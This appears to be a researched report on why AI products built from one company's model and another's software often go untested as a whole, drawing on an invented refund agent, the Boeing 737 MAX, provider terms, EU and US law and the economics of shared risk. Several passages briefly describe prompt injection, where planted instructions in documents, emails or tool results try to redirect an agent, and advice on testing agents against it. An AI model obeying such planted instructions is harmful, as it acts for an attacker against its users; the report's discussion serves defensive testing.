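# AI products that no one tests as a whole: the gap between model providers and application builders

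## The parts of an AI product and who controls them

Most AI products come from more than one company. A model provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains an AI model and supplies it to others, usually over the internet and for a fee. An application builder turns the model into something people can use, such as a chatbot on a bank's website or a browser that books flights, by adding software, instructions, tools or data. The deployer is the organisation that puts the finished product to use. The builder and deployer are sometimes the same company, and occasionally one company fills all three roles.

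Model providers test their models before release, but this does not mean that anyone tests the integrated product, which is the model together with everything added to it, as the user meets it. The provider cannot know every use that builders will find for a model and may leave the risks of each use to them. The builder may treat the provider's test results as good enough for the product too. If both do so, nobody tests the integrated product. The problem is most pressing for agents, which are AI products that take actions through tools, in several steps, with limited human input. An agent can mistakenly move money or delete files before anyone has read its output.

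### A refund agent, layer by layer

In an invented example, an online shoe shop wants a chat agent to handle returns. It rents one from a company that makes customer-service software, and that company rents a model from a model provider. A customer writes that her boots leak. The agent looks up her order, checks it against the shop's returns policy, and either refunds her or explains why not.

The product works in a loop. The harness, which is the software around the model, sends the model a block of text containing the shop's instructions, the customer's message and a list of available tools. If the model returns a reply, the harness shows it to the customer. If the model returns a request to use a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. The model only produces text, and the harness carries out any actions, including those that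 involve the shop's money.

| Layer | In the refund agent | Who makes or sets it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces replies and tool requests | Model provider | The provider; everyone else sees only what goes in and comes out |
| Harness | Runs the loop, applies time limits and checks | Software company | Software company |
| Instructions | "Refund unworn shoes within 30 days" | Software company writes a template, shop fills it in | Both of them |
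| Data | Orders, returns policy, past chats | Shop | Shop; the others at most see what the agent retrieves |
| Connectors | Links to the order system and the payment company | Software company, payment company or an outside developer | Whoever wrote each one |
| Permissions | How much the agent may refund, and from which account | Shop's administrator | Shop and payment company |
| Users | Customers, and staff who approve large refunds | Nobody | Shop, through chat logs |

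Connectors, the software that lets an agent use an outside service, complicate the division of control. Many follow a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so a shop may be able to add a connector that neither the software company nor the model provider has seen.

Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe a customer-service chatbot with much the same division of labour. They argue that each party generally sees and controls only the parts it manages, and that typically nobody sees the whole. An open model, whose inner workings anyone can download and study, is only a limited help because the software around it can stay closed. They also note that one company's application is another's component. The refund agent is the software company's finished product but only one part of the shoe shop's website.

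### Two levels of test

A model-level test examines a model outside any particular product, while a system-level test examines the integrated product with its real instructions, tools, permissions and data. The provider of the refund agent's model could use model-level tests to check whether the model follows a written policy, stays polite with abusive customers and picks the right tool from a list. These checks are useful, but they would not reveal the following fault.

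On a busy day, the payment company needs 30 seconds to confirm a refund, but the harness waits only 20 seconds before sending the model a message that the tool did not respond. The model reasonably requests the refund again, and both refunds go through. The payment company's system worked, the harness's time limit is ordinary, and the second attempt might have scored well for persistence in a model-level test. This is an integration fault, a failure caused by how parts work together, even though each part may work as designed. To find it, a builder needs to run the real harness and the real connector at realistic speed. A builder who tests the agent against a practice payment account that answers instantly will also miss it.

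Neumann and Singh point out that system-level tests also have a weakness. Someone who tests an application as a black box, looking only at inputs and outputs, may notice a failure without learning which parts produced it. A tester at the shoe shop would see two refunds and might well blame the model. Agents are even harder to test because they can select tools as they run, so a combination that fails in use may be one that nobody tested. Neumann and Singh therefore want tests that trace effects from part to part, alongside the existing tests of models. They use a conceptual argument and hypothetical examples to explain how such faults could escape notice, but they don't measure how often this happens.

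### Three real products

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025 and profiles three of them in detail. These three differ mainly in how many companies control their layers.

OpenAI both trains the model and builds the harness for ChatGPT Agent. The agent works in a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, with limited network access from its command line, and the user has to approve sensitive steps such as paying at a checkout. OpenAI also published a system card for the agent itself, a report on how it tested the product and what it found. Only four agents in the Index have one. The tests included jailbreaks, or attempts to talk a model out of its rules, and the agent's capacity for cyberattacks. A company that controls both the model and the harness can test them together, but it still has little control over the websites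 the agent visits.

Comet is a browser with a built-in agent from Perplexity, an AI search company. Among Western developers, Staufer and colleagues count only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as running their own models, which would mean Perplexity builds on other companies' models. Perplexity does control the browser in which the agent works. Once a user sets a task, Comet carries it out without the approval steps that ChatGPT Agent has for sensitive actions. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation specific to the agent and no testing by outsiders. Comet's online entry in the AI Agent Index is somewhat fuller than the published profile. It lists some safety testing against malicious prompts, but nothing on isolating the agent from the rest of the user's machine.

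Three parties control parts of Breeze, an AI product from the business-software company HubSpot. OpenAI supplied the models at the time of the Index. HubSpot runs the platform, selects the model automatically and adds a protective layer called PurpleLlama. The customer fills in fields in ready-made prompts, sets permissions and chooses which actions need approval. Approval is on by default, but an agent that starts automatically, for instance when a database record changes, can run in the background without it. HubSpot hired a firm to attempt a break-in but did not publish the method or the results. According to Staufer and colleagues, HubSpot cannot anticipate every setting in which customers will use an agent, and customers cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves.

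The model provider may know even less. HubSpot lists "zero data retention" by the model among the security controls for Breeze features. Customers have good reason to want that, but it presumably leaves the provider with no stored conversations that could show an agent has gone wrong. The layers also change. *HubSpot Breeze Agent Security Risks*, a profile by the security vendor Adversa AI, lists both OpenAI and Anthropic models under Breeze, so the Index's description may already be out of date, and a customer who tested an agent in 2025 may now have a different model under it.

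Staufer and colleagues conclude that buyers and regulators who rely on documents that cover only the model risk being falsely reassured. That seems right for Breeze, where customers choose the permissions and triggers, so no document about the model could cover them. It applies less to ChatGPT Agent, whose maker can at least test its own defaults.

### Where the joins can fail

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews research on audits that cover more than the model, and groups the points where integration can fail into three sites. Its examples are medical, but the refund agent has all three sites.

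Some failures occur between the components of a single AI system. In one example, patient records pick up formatting errors on the way into a diagnostic model, and the errors change its output. The double refund is also a failure of this kind. These faults tend to pass in sequence from one component to the next, so a developer with access to the components can trace them comparatively easily.

Other failures occur between a system and its surroundings, including the people who work with it. Davis and colleagues give the example of doctors fitting a hospital's diagnostic recommendations into how they prioritise patients. At the shoe shop, large refunds go to an employee for approval. If she receives 300 a day and clears them all before lunch, the approval step is not working as a safeguard. A tester would have to watch her work to find that out.

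Failures can also occur between two or more AI systems. For example, a commercial language model may summarise a patient's record, and a separate model may use the summary to predict risks that guide treatment. Similarly, the refund agent could write a note on each case that the payment company's fraud detector takes as input. If the agent describes anyone who types a valid order number as "verified", the detector may score fraudsters as safe, even if each company tested its own system carefully. Davis and colleagues also include the step of putting a general-purpose model into a specific product at this site, and they acknowledge that the sites therefore overlap.

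### The aerospace rule and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft makers have audited integration since the 1960s. Davis and colleagues take from that field the rule that evidence must come from the same level as the fault, so system-level faults need system-level tests. Aviation audits also require independent outside auditors and a traceable process under a recognised standard. Auditors look for faults such as steps that run out of order, safety margins that shrink when someone adds or removes a part, and warnings that fail to reach the people who need them. The double refund partly resembles the first and last of these, since the timing was off and the harness received no signal that a payment was still pending.

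Davis and colleagues use the Boeing 737 MAX as their example. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a software function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed the aircraft pitched too steeply against the oncoming air. On both flights, one sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly.

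Boeing tested unwanted MCAS movement by putting pilots in a flight simulator and moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a September 2019 report by the NTSB, the US accident investigator. The pilots felt the controls grow heavy and saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop. Boeing did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause the movement. On the accident flights, that reading also set off a stick shaker, which warns of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing had assumed that crews would recognise the problem and act at once, and rated the hazard "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The crews of both accident flights, and of an earlier flight with the same fault, did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several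 simultaneous alerts would affect pilots' responses.

*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by an international panel of regulators called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found that the certification documents Boeing submitted did not evaluate MCAS as one complete, integrated function. Boeing had also extended MCAS from high-speed manoeuvres to low-speed flight without consistently updating the safety analyses. The report recommended assessing aircraft functions at the level of the whole aircraft. Boeing later supplied an integrated system safety assessment, dated 25 August 2020, which the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) accepted.

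The parallel with AI is imperfect. One manufacturer was responsible for the whole aircraft and a regulator had to approve it, yet neither stopped the dangerous combination. Separate companies often make the parts of an AI product, and Davis and colleagues find that AI largely lacks the audit conditions that aviation has.

### Three grades of evidence

"Nobody tested it" is a negative claim, and the evidence for it comes in three grades.

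Grade one, the most direct evidence, is a party's statement that it did not test. The statement covers only that party's work. Even if the software company admits that it never ran the refund agent against a live payment system, the shop may have done so.

Grade two covers products for which nobody has published a test. Staufer and colleagues write "None found" where they could find no public information, and keep "None" for confirmed absence. Their profile of Perplexity's Comet browser, current to the end of 2025, lists no outside testing. On 20 February 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits disclosed in *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) that Perplexity had hired it to test the browser's AI features before launch. The audit dated from April 2025. A lack of published tests is therefore good evidence of what buyers and regulators can know, but much weaker evidence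 of what companies did.

Grade three covers cases where tests existed but missed the combination that failed. The 737 MAX exemplifies this grade. Evidence for it requires both a failure and a record of the earlier tests, and outsiders often get the record only after an accident, when investigators can open the files. Hindsight is a risk, because after any failure someone can describe the test that would have caught it. That objection is weak in Boeing's case. MCAS acted on a sensor reading, so a false reading was an obvious way to trigger it, and the regulator's guidance already called for considering failures in combination.

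## What company documents and laws say about who should test

Model providers tell builders to test their own products, but mostly in developer guides, which builders don't have to follow. The contracts that builders accept are less specific about testing than about who bears the loss when something goes wrong.

### What model providers ask of builders

Google's *Safety guidance* for developers who use its Gemini models gives the fullest advice. Google holds the "application owner" responsible for knowing who the users are and how the product could harm them, and it recommends both benchmarking and adversarial testing. In benchmarking, the builder picks measures that reflect how the application could go wrong and decides in advance what result would be acceptable. In adversarial testing, people or another language model try to break the application. Google warns against relying too much on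 ready-made tests, because builders will probably need to make their own test data. The right amount of testing depends on the product. A haiku generator can do less damage than a tool that helps law firms draft contracts, though it may attract a wider range of users and more unusual requests.

A builder who did all this would be testing at the system level, but perhaps too narrowly. In the guide, Google defines safety as a model's ability to avoid harming its users, and gives toxic language and stereotypes as examples. A builder could follow the guide closely and still miss the refund agent's double payment, which involved no objectionable text.

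In *Safety best practices*, OpenAI tells developers, "We recommend 'red-teaming' your application," meaning that they should attack the product as a hostile user would. It also advises them to test ordinary inputs and check whether the product goes off topic or is vulnerable to prompt injection, which is text that tricks a model into following someone else's instructions.

The most concrete advice for agents is in Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections*. It advises builders to test the agent before release with documents, emails and tool results that contain planted instructions, checking that the model ignores these and that the product's own screening and confirmation steps catch any that it follows. This tests the model and the harness together, though only against one kind of attack. A builder could easily miss this advice. Anthropic's older support page, *I’m planning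 to launch a product using the Claude API*, calls safety "a shared responsibility" and recommends filtering content, telling users that they are dealing with AI, and having a professional review sensitive material, but it does not recommend testing.

The contracts are binding, but they concern outputs. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require the customer to judge whether outputs suit its use case before using or sharing them. A 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement makes business customers "solely responsible" for much the same judgement. In the double-refund example, each output was reasonable and the fault lay in a time limit. A builder could review a thousand outputs and satisfy either clause without ever running the agent against a slow payment service.

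Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires anyone who builds or deploys an agent to make sure that what it does through tools, browsers and connected systems complies with the policy. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. The policy has extra rules for uses that affect people's health, legal rights, finances or jobs. For instance, if a model recommends rejecting a job applicant, a qualified person must review the recommendation before anyone acts on it, and the applicant must be told that AI played a part.

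The policy also covers machinery that acts on a model's output without human approval. Someone must be able to stop the machine at any time, and the machine or a separate controller must enforce limits such as those on speed, force and dose. This is a sensible precaution against untested combinations, because a speed limit built into the controller holds whatever the model does. But these safeguards all apply during use, and the closest Anthropic comes to a pre-release test is advising people who connect a model to hardware to assess what could go wrong. The refund agent isn't in any of the high-risk categories, so its builder mainly has to disclose that customers are talking to an AI and keep the agent within the general rules.

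Providers describe their own role as testing models. Anthropic puts each new model through safety evaluations, risk assessments and bias evaluations before release, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude*. Some provider tests also cover tools. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's system card for that model, attacks succeeded more often through tools and outside content than through direct chat. Builders therefore have reason to doubt that a good chat score predicts how an agent will behave. But OpenAI could not have tested the model with every builder's tools.

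### Downloadable models

When a company releases a model for anyone to download, it gives up most of its control over the products built with it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), released with two such models that August, explains that OpenAI chose the term "model card" over "system card" because many other people would build the systems and make their own decisions about keeping them safe. It adds that some builders would need extra safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's own hosted products.

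In one demanding test, OpenAI retrained the larger model as an attacker might, to see whether it could become dangerous in biology, chemistry or cyberattacks. OpenAI concluded that the model stayed below the company's "High" threshold. The test gives builders some assurance about the worst misuse of the model, but no information about any product they might build with it.

Meta addresses builders more directly. In the Llama 4 model card, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, Meta asks developers to do "safety testing and tuning tailored to their specific applications" before deployment. It also states there that its language models are not designed to run in isolation and belong inside a larger system with further protections. Meta thus explicitly assigns testing of the whole product to the builder, though as a recommendation. According to ConductAtlas's automated analysis, the card sets no minimum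 standard for the tests.

The further protections can also be someone else's model. Llama Guard 4 is a Meta model that classifies text and images as safe or unsafe, and builders can put it in front of another model as a filter. NVIDIA, which distributes it, says in *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* that it neither owns nor developed the filter, and refers readers to Meta's card. A builder who follows the advice to add protection this way has one more component that its maker tested separately.

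### Connectors and the user as integrator

Responsibility is harder to assign when a product uses outside tools. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, cover apps that let ChatGPT exchange information with other companies' services. Third-party apps are "not developed or verified by OpenAI". OpenAI may review them but accepts no obligation to do so. Users enable them at their own risk, and OpenAI tells them to add an app only if they know and trust the service behind it and have read its terms.

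Who OpenAI holds responsible depends on the product. Someone who makes a GPT, a customised version of ChatGPT, is solely responsible for its configuration, the services it connects to and the resulting output. With dots, OpenAI's personal agents, the user is responsible and must give clear instructions, set limits, review what the agent does and watch their accounts for mistaken purchases.

This may work tolerably for a single app, since its maker can at least test it with ChatGPT, but it may not work as well for combinations of apps. Suppose a user enables one company's email app and another company's payment app, and a fraudulent invoice arrives by email. The app makers may not know that the user has both apps, and OpenAI has not promised to verify either one. The user has in effect integrated the product, and only she knows everything it contains. But she has no access to the code and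 no practice account, and she probably doesn't think of herself as having built anything.

Under its terms, Anthropic is similarly "not responsible" for third-party features that customers choose to use. Meta instead assigned the task to builders in 2024, when its *Responsible Use Guide* told developers to assess the integrity of any third-party service they planned to connect and to use reputable suppliers. Software companies have a fair chance of doing that, unlike most ChatGPT users.

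Providers draw the same boundary when they accept risk. OpenAI and Anthropic promise to defend paying business customers against certain intellectual-property claims, but not against claims that arise from combining the model's output with other companies' technology. OpenAI also separates its own safeguards from the review of each tool request, which happens inside the builder's application, in its documentation on access to its cybersecurity models.

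A model provider can test a finished product if someone pays for the testing. OpenAI's *Red teaming* describes a managed service that tests large customers' applications and agents before release, and points other developers to Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool. Customers may submit only code and other assets that they own or have express permission to test. They also need OpenAI's written permission before using the service to look for weaknesses in third-party code. These rules presumably keep people from using the service to find weaknesses in other companies' software. They could also mean that the test has to leave out the connector the builder knows least about.

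### What builders tell their customers

Application builders use much the same language with their own customers. Replit, which lets people create software by describing it to an AI, makes users solely responsible for judging whether the AI's output is accurate and suitable, according to ConductAtlas's summary of its terms. Replicate runs other developers' models for customers. Its terms for marketplace models disclaim control over the models' security and operation, and over how well they integrate with Replicate's own services, according to ConductAtlas.

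Some builders give customers the means to test. *Safety, Testing and Publishing*, a tutorial from the agent platform Kore.ai, takes customers through adding safeguards, inventing test users and scenarios, and running a batch of evaluations before they publish an agent. The customer still has to choose scenarios that matter. eesel AI, which sells customer-service agents, presents OpenAI's advice as a burden that its product removes. Its *OpenAI safety best practices* describes red-teaming as slow, specialised work and offers the company's simulation feature as an automated stress test. eesel AI has a commercial interest in making red-teaming look hard, but its pitch makes sense only if many businesses would rather not do the testing themselves.

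Builders also publish trust pages, which typically list security certificates. A SOC 2 report gives an auditor's opinion on how a company protects the systems and data in its care. ISO 27001 certification means an outside body has checked how the company manages information security, and ISO 42001 is a similar certification for how it manages AI. These show something about a company's habits, but an auditor could approve the refund agent's maker on all three without ever asking the agent for a refund. SOC 2 has an optional category on whether a system processes data completely, accurately and on time. Including it would come closer to testing the agent itself, but the company being audited chooses whether to do so.

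Terms of service and trust pages show who a company expects to do the testing, which can differ from who does it. Lawyers write disclaimers to limit lawsuits, and a company that disclaims everything may still test thoroughly. Perplexity commissioned its audit of Comet well before the public could learn of the audit. A guide that recommends red-teaming also doesn't show that any of its readers did it.

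### What the law requires before release

Many laws that apply to AI products can make someone pay after a product has done harm, but don't require anyone to test it before release.

| Law | Must someone test the whole product before release? | Who can face a claim or penalty afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Yes, the provider of the system, from December 2027 or August 2028 | The provider and others with duties under the Act, through fines |
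| EU AI Act, most other products | No | Anyone who breaks the Act's narrower duties, through fines |
| EU Product Liability Directive | No | Maker of the finished product, and sometimes the maker of a component |
| General US liability law | No | Unsettled between model provider, builder and deployer |
| US medical device law | Yes, the device's manufacturer, for all but the simplest devices | Mainly the manufacturer |

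The EU's AI Act, the main European law on AI, regulates models and systems separately. A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks and fit into many products. Davis and colleagues explain that when an integrator builds such a model into a product, the result is a general-purpose system. The Act uses "provider" for both models and systems. The provider of a system is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The company that makes the refund agent is therefore a system provider, even if it never changed the model, and the shoe shop is a deployer.

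The Act requires providers to test whole systems, but only high-risk ones, such as software for screening job applicants or scoring people's credit. Providers must test these systems before release, against measures set in advance that suit the system's purpose. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, they can certify their own compliance. These duties were due to start in August 2026. Under amendments that the European Parliament and the EU's member states agreed in May 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover.

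The duties on general-purpose models began earlier, in August 2025. Companies that make the most powerful models must evaluate them and test them against attack. A voluntary code of practice asks these companies to consider the software they can reasonably foresee others building around the model. As of December 2026, the AI Act requires some companies to test their models but does not yet require anyone to test a product built on one.

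The testing duty would not cover the refund agent even after 2027, because customer service is not on the high-risk list. Davis and colleagues cite a legal analysis that finds only two duties aimed directly at general-purpose systems. Providers must mark AI-generated output so that machines can recognise it, and they must cooperate with the authorities, but neither duty would have exposed the double refund.

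A deployer can also become a provider, perhaps without noticing, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use. If the shoe shop told its general office agent to rank job applicants, the shop could take on all of a provider's duties, including testing. The original supplier would normally have to help with information and technical access. But it can avoid handing over its documentation if it clearly ruled out high-risk use beforehand, for example in its terms of service, and the new provider could then have less to work with. Davis and colleagues also note that it remains unclear how much an integrator must change a system before legal duties apply.

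Providers of general-purpose models must describe their models' capabilities and limits to companies that build on them, with an exception for many open models. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want providers to explain what each model-level evaluation was for and what it could not show. Most of these authors work at Google DeepMind, so the proposal comes partly from a model provider's own staff. Such explanations would still make it harder for builders to mistake a model's results for a test of their product.

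### Who pays after harm

The EU has rewritten its Product Liability Directive to cover software, including AI. The new version applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes the manufacturer of a defective product pay for certain harm even if it was not careless, and a contract with the injured person cannot remove that liability. The directive does not require manufacturers to test their products.

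The directive deals with integration unusually well. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people will connect to it. A component's maker is also liable if the component was defective and made the finished product defective, but has a defence if the fault lies in the finished product's design. If the components are sound and the fault lies in how they were integrated, the claim is therefore mainly against the company that put them together. Where several companies are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide the cost.

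However, only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses, including injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data. The shoe shop is a business that lost money, so it would have to rely on its contracts.

In the United States, no general federal law requires anyone to test an AI product as a whole before release. The rules on who is liable for harm come mostly from state courts and are still unsettled for agents. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, whose lawyers expect courts to ask whether the company that deployed an agent had authorised its actions. This suggests the deployer would be liable. But in one early case, a court allowed discrimination claims against Workday to proceed on the theory that its screening software acted as an agent of the employers who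 used it, which could make the vendor directly liable.

Injured people can also argue that a product had a defective design or lacked safeguards, or that its maker failed to warn them. In these cases US courts often apply a rule similar to the European one, under which the maker of a sound component is not liable for the finished product unless it took a substantial part in the integration. This again makes the builder more likely to be liable for integration faults. It might also make a model provider wary of helping builders test, in case a court treats that help as taking part in the integration.

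Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm by itself. The law does not specify which of those parties should pay.

A separate dispute could make realistic testing harder. In March 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked Perplexity's shopping agent from logging in to Amazon accounts. The account holders had asked the agent to log in, but the court held that Perplexity also needed Amazon's permission, which it did not have. PYMNTS reported in June that the case was on appeal. If the ruling stands, a builder may need a website's consent even to test its agent there before release.

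### Medical devices

US law requires the manufacturer of all but the simplest medical devices to validate the design before release. The manufacturer is the company that designs and makes the finished device, and validation means showing that a representative version does its job for its intended users. Since February 2026, the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) quality rules for medical devices have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard. Under this standard, if a device has to work with other devices, the manufacturer must validate it while it is connected to them. Under the same rule, the manufacturer of the refund agent would have had to test it with the payment company's system, though perhaps not with a busy day's traffic.

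The FDA's guidance on off-the-shelf software holds a medical device manufacturer responsible for the safety of its device, while recognising that the manufacturer gives up control over how such software develops. Davis and colleagues describe how manufacturers also audit their suppliers under ISO 13485 to check that outside components integrate properly. Medical device law therefore requires what the AI providers' guides only recommend, which is that the integrator test the whole product.

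The law is clear only for products that count as medical devices. A product is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, and makers have some control over what they declare. OpenAI states that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any condition. It also sells ChatGPT for Healthcare, whose more precise terms forbid clinicians from relying primarily on its output for decisions about a patient, or using it to analyse medical images, heart traces or genetic sequences. This wording closely follows a 2016 exemption in US law, which excludes some software for clinicians from device regulation on similar conditions. OpenAI gives no reason for the wording, but it helps the company argue that the product is not a device and that no one has to validate it for the FDA. A start-up that built a diagnostic tool on the same model could not make that argument and would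 have to validate the whole tool.

### Whether liability is enough

The current US administration thinks liability works better than new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best way to guarantee safety is to hold "the creators" liable for what they build, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, agrees.

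There is a good case for relying on liability instead of a general duty to test. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for faults, knows its product better than any legislator, and can match the effort to the risk. A general duty would need rules that made sense for both Google's haiku generator and the contract tool. Goemans and colleagues doubt that it would be feasible or useful to require frontier-level safety work, beyond what existing law demands, from most companies that build on models. They would concentrate on products that make a model much more capable, where they think the builder is best placed to take at least some of the responsibility. But they are concerned with dangerous abilities, and an agent without any can still send money to the wrong person. Even a duty to test, with a regulator to enforce it, did not guarantee safety at Boeing.

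Somebody has to trace the harm to a party before anyone pays. Bessent's word "creators" doesn't identify that party, since the refund agent has at least three creators. The shop would probably start with the software company, which could blame the slow payment service or the model that requested a second refund. The evidence would be spread among these companies, and the model provider may have kept none of it. Neumann and Singh's warning about black-box tests applies to lawsuits too.

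Contracts limit what the shop or the software company could recover. The Anthropic terms generally cap each side's liability to the other at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and exclude lost profits. Frankfurt Kurnit's lawyers point out that such terms do not bind consumers or regulators. But few people will sue over one wrong refund, and a fault that costs thousands of customers a little each may never reach a court.

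The main US law against hacking requires intent, which is hard to prove when an agent acted on its own. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warns in Stanciuc's report that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and no one would be liable. Two proposals in Congress would narrow this gap. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want developers to be liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Both proposals focus on developers, and as Stanciuc describes them, neither requires a test of the finished product. On 9 October the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm. Like liability, that instruction applies only after something has gone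 wrong.

The tracing problem is a strong objection to relying on current US law but a weaker one to liability in general, because legislators can reduce the problem, as the EU has done. Under the EU's new directive, a court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult and the claim is at least likely to be true. The injured person doesn't have to work out how the harness and the model interacted before suing the company whose name is on the product. How much this leads companies to test beforehand depends on how the expected cost is divided between them.

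Written expectations and liability may also come to reinforce each other. Lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit warn that conduct considered reasonable care today could look negligent once industry standards become firmer, according to PYMNTS. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now advise builders to attack their own applications before release. If a builder skipped that step and then faced a negligence claim, the plaintiff might quote that advice in court as evidence that the precaution was known.

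## Why neither company may find testing worthwhile: theory

A company's incentive to test a product depends on how much it would lose if the product failed. When several parties share that loss, each may find that testing would cost it more than it would save, even though the test would save the group more than it costs. This argument, from the economics of shared risks, explains how sensible companies could leave a product untested, but it can't show how many do.

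### When a test pays for itself

A company that counts only its own costs will test when

(chance of a fault) × (chance the test finds it) × (loss) × (share of the loss it bears) > cost of testing.

The left side is what the test saves that company on average. This simple version assumes that a fault costs little to fix once someone has found it.

In an invented example, an agent has a 5% chance of containing a fault that would cause a $2 million loss. A test would find the fault 80% of the time, so it would save 0.05 × 0.8 × $2 million = $80,000 on average.

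| Party | Share of the loss | Average saving from a test | Cost of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | 10% | $8,000 | $60,000 |
| Builder | 40% | $32,000 | $50,000 |
| Users | 50% | $40,000 | Not able to test |

The builder could run the test for $50,000, which would leave the three parties $30,000 better off in total. But the builder would get only $32,000 of the $80,000 benefit, so it doesn't test. Its share of the loss would have to exceed 62.5% for the test to pay for itself. The provider bears a smaller share of the loss, and testing would cost it more, perhaps because its staff would first have to learn how the product works.

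The two companies could try to split the cost of the test, but together they would save only $40,000, which is less than it costs. If the builder's share were 55%, their joint saving would rise to $52,000, and they could agree that the provider would pay between $6,000 and $8,000 towards the test. Together they would gain $2,000 from the deal, which a few hours of legal fees could use up.

The same arithmetic may explain why providers test their models at all. If eight products would inherit the same fault from a model, and one $60,000 test of the model could find it, the provider would save 8 × $8,000 = $64,000, so it would run the test. Finding a fault that exists in only one product would save the provider only $8,000.

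The economist Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* gives a more general version of the argument. In his model, each party weighs the cost of its own effort against its own benefit from a working system and ignores the benefit to others. If reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work and the others free-ride. Total effort is always lower than would be best for the group. It can be lower still when the parties act in turn, because the first can do nothing and leave the work to the second, even if the first has somewhat more to gain.

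Varian also considers systems that are only as reliable as their least careful contributor. Integration faults seem closer to this case, since extra work on the model would not correct a time limit in the harness. Reliability in such systems depends on the party with the least to gain relative to its costs. Making one party pay for every failure generally does not produce the best level of effort there, and a court would have to hold each party to a standard of care.

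*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the checking of AI systems across a whole economy. In its model, a deployer pays the full cost of its checks, but other deployers also benefit from the tools and safety knowledge those checks produce. As the deployer's share of the harm approaches zero, so does its checking effort. Outside evaluators might fill the gap, but according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), their pay typically doesn't reflect the value of their measurements to downstream companies.

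### False reassurance

A builder that bears the whole loss may still not test. In the same invented example, a $50,000 test would save it the full $80,000, so testing is worthwhile. But if the builder reads the provider's test results and concludes that the chance of a fault is only 2%, it would expect the test to save 0.02 × 0.8 × $2 million = $32,000, and would skip it. With these numbers, the builder stops testing once it puts the chance of a fault below about 3.1%.

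Skipping the test saves the builder $18,000 on average if it is right about the risk, but costs it $30,000 on average if the chance of a fault is still 5%. More liability would not necessarily correct that misjudgment, because the builder already bears all of the loss.

Whether the builder is right depends on where the faults come from. Suppose three of the five percentage points come from the model itself and two from the way the product combines its parts. If the provider finds and fixes every fault in the model, the remaining chance really is about 2%. But if only one point comes from the model and four from the combination, fixing every fault in the model still leaves a chance of 4%. A test would then save $64,000, and the builder should run it. The provider's results could look equally good in both cases, so the builder may not be able to use them to decide whether to test.

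Traditional software engineering doesn't support skipping the test either. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a review of 262 papers related to the validation of agents, describes the classical assumption that evidence about components supports claims about a whole system when engineers add integration tests over a limited set of interactions. Even that assumption is harder to rely on with agents, because an agent can take different paths from the same starting point, depends on outside services and people's responses, and may change its behaviour as its memory fills up or someone updates a part.

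The builder's belief is therefore most reasonable when the product stays close to what the provider tested, such as a chatbot that has no tools or memory, holds short conversations and runs the exact model version tested. The belief is much less reasonable for an agent with access to a payment account.

A builder that runs its own tests still benefits from the provider's. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that an audit of a company building on a model would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model or system. But it also calls for further assessments of how systems behave in particular high-risk settings.

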